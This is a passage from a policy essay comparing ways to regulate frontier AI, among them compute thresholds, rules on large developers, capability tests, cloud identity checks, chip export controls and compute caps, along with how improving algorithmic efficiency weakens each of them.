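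Raising the compute threshold makes sense if the purpose is to watch the frontier. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above 10^26 will grow from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator with a small staff would want to concentrate on the newest. Keeping an older capability scarce would require lowering the threshold, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes.

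Monitoring frontier models can still serve the mass-market standard by giving defenders early notice. Suppose a developer trains a model for three months and tests it for two, and open-weight models match it five months after release. Defenders who learn about the model on release day have five months to prepare. Those who learn about it when training starts have ten, although at that point nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do.

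The American laws make poor use of this advantage. In New York a developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, which could give officials an earlier warning. But these summaries are confidential, and the law doesn't require officials to warn the hospitals or software maintainers who would have to prepare. The EU's rule is better on timing because it requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

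### Other places to intervene

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of large models. The law would apply to any company that spent more than a certain amount on AI research or computing each year. They count five to ten such firms in the United States. The law would cover everything risky these companies did, including how they guarded their algorithmic secrets, and it would cover their small models, such as o1-mini, as well as their large ones.

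The FRONTIER Act adopts only part of this idea. Its safety plans and audits apply to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over three years, and it requires outside evaluators only for those that have spent $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion. But a developer must also have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, so the spending test narrows the law's reach and developers that have trained only smaller models remain exempt.

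Rules on large developers are a good way to learn about new capabilities, but they are much less useful for controlling cheap copies, which can come from companies too small for the rules to cover. The states' $500 million revenue test could exempt some of the suppliers that matter most under the mass-market standard, because a company that gives its weights away may earn little from them.

Capability tests address the danger more directly than compute thresholds do. A model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen fails the test, whether training it took 10^26 FLOP or a hundredth of that. It is hard to decide which of the many thousands of published models to test. A regulator could start with the largest models and, once one of them showed a dangerous capability, run a cheap screening test on any smaller model that scored nearly as well as that one on general benchmarks. Ball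 and Ramakrishnan doubt that a law can rely on such tests yet, because researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. This disagreement is a bigger problem for testing deception than for testing virology, where evaluators can at least watch whether beginners succeed.

Cloud companies could also check who rents their chips. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records of them and report any who trained a large model. Cloud companies bill for every hour of use, so they already know roughly how much computation each customer buys.

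Identity checks would work for much smaller training runs than today's thresholds cover. A good AI chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, so even a run of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP would occupy a thousand chips for three and a half months, and a cloud company would notice such a customer. A developer could split the work among several providers, but no decentralised run had reached that size by January 2026. The checks would be far less useful against someone who only wanted to run a downloaded model, because that may take a single server, and cloud companies rent out vast numbers of servers for ordinary purposes.

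Chip export controls act one step earlier by restricting a physical input, as controls on chemical precursors do. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has tightened and loosened the rules several times. The rules make training more expensive in China and probably reduce the number of developers there. They haven't kept capabilities off the mass market, because Chinese companies still publish models only a few months behind the best American ones. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can measure by how much. The controls also don't stop American or French developers from publishing their weights.

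| Measure | Market indicator it mainly affects | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | None directly; they provide information | Later models that need less training |
| Rules on large developers | Openness of sale, for those companies' models | Models from small developers |
| Capability tests | Openness of sale, if a failed test blocks release; they also measure the skill required | Models that nobody tests |
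| Cloud identity checks | Number of suppliers | Developers with their own chips, and people running downloaded models |
| Chip export controls | Number of suppliers, and their costs | Smuggled chips, and weights published anywhere |

Chip controls and identity checks have little effect on the number of buyers once a model's weights are public. They are most useful before that, when they can reduce the number of developers able to publish a capable model.

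### Following a capability downwards

A legislature could try to keep the cheap versions covered by lowering the threshold each year. If efficiency tripled each year, the American threshold would have to fall from 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years, about 4 × 10^23 after five and 1.7 × 10^21 after ten. At today's assumed price of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, a training run at the five-year threshold would cost about $410,000, which a university department or a start-up could afford. A run at the ten-year threshold would cost $1,700 and take a single chip about seven weeks.

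The law would then apply to graduate students. If an audit and a safety plan cost $200,000, they would add 0.2% to the cost of a $100 million run but nearly 50% to the cost of the $410,000 run. Some small developers would give up, leaving the large ones with less competition. Academics who study why models deceive people or how to make models safer often train small models for their experiments, so they would have to do the same paperwork.

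New York exempts its universities when they do academic research. The exemption carries little risk as long as hardly any university can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If the threshold were much lower, the exemption would cover many capable models, and a university could publish their weights. Removing the exemption would then burden thousands of harmless projects to catch a few dangerous ones.

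Enforcement would get harder too. Officials can keep track of 30 models, but a threshold that reached single chips would require them to monitor ordinary offices and homes, as in Toner's uranium example. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that even a fixed threshold could leave a regulator with too few experts as more models cross it.

A narrower rule would lower the compute threshold only for models trained on hazardous material, such as detailed virology data. It would not affect most universities and start-ups. But the regulator would have to know what was in the training data, and the rule would work poorly against hacking for the same reason that removing hazardous material from training data works poorly.

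### A cap instead of a threshold

Reporting rules require developers to file reports on models trained above a compute threshold. People who want to prohibit superintelligence would instead use training compute to set a cap, above which developers may not train a model at all. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which is a hundredth of the American threshold and would forbid many models that California's reporting rules don't cover.

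Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP in *Keep the Future Human* is more permissive, but it covers all the computation behind a model's output, not only training. He adds a speed limit of 10^20 operations per second for running a model, which addresses some of the extra ability that comes from thinking longer or faster. Developers would have to report their computation once it reached 10^25 FLOP. The chips could help enforce the limits, for example by connecting only to chips in an approved group, or by stopping work unless a regulator kept renewing their licence.

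Better algorithms also weaken a compute cap. If they become three times as efficient each year, a developer that stayed under 10^27 FLOP could, after three years, build a model that would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP today. Aguirre accepts that the cap might have to be lowered, and that as chips improve, the rules would cover ever smaller clusters and eventually perhaps single processors. Scher and colleagues would also ban research towards superintelligence, which could slow the weakening of the cap. None of the threshold laws restricts research.

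Mistakes do much more harm with a cap than with a reporting threshold. A threshold set too low makes a company write an unnecessary report, whereas a cap set too low prevents useful models in medicine or engineering, and one set too high may permit the system it was meant to prevent. One state can enforce a threshold on its own, but a developer can avoid a national cap by training abroad, so Aguirre wants an agreement that includes at least the United States and China.

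Unlike a threshold, a cap that held would prevent anyone from building the expensive first version of a capability that needed more computation than the cap allowed. With no first version to steal, distil or publish, the capability couldn't become a mass-market product until better algorithms brought it within the limit.
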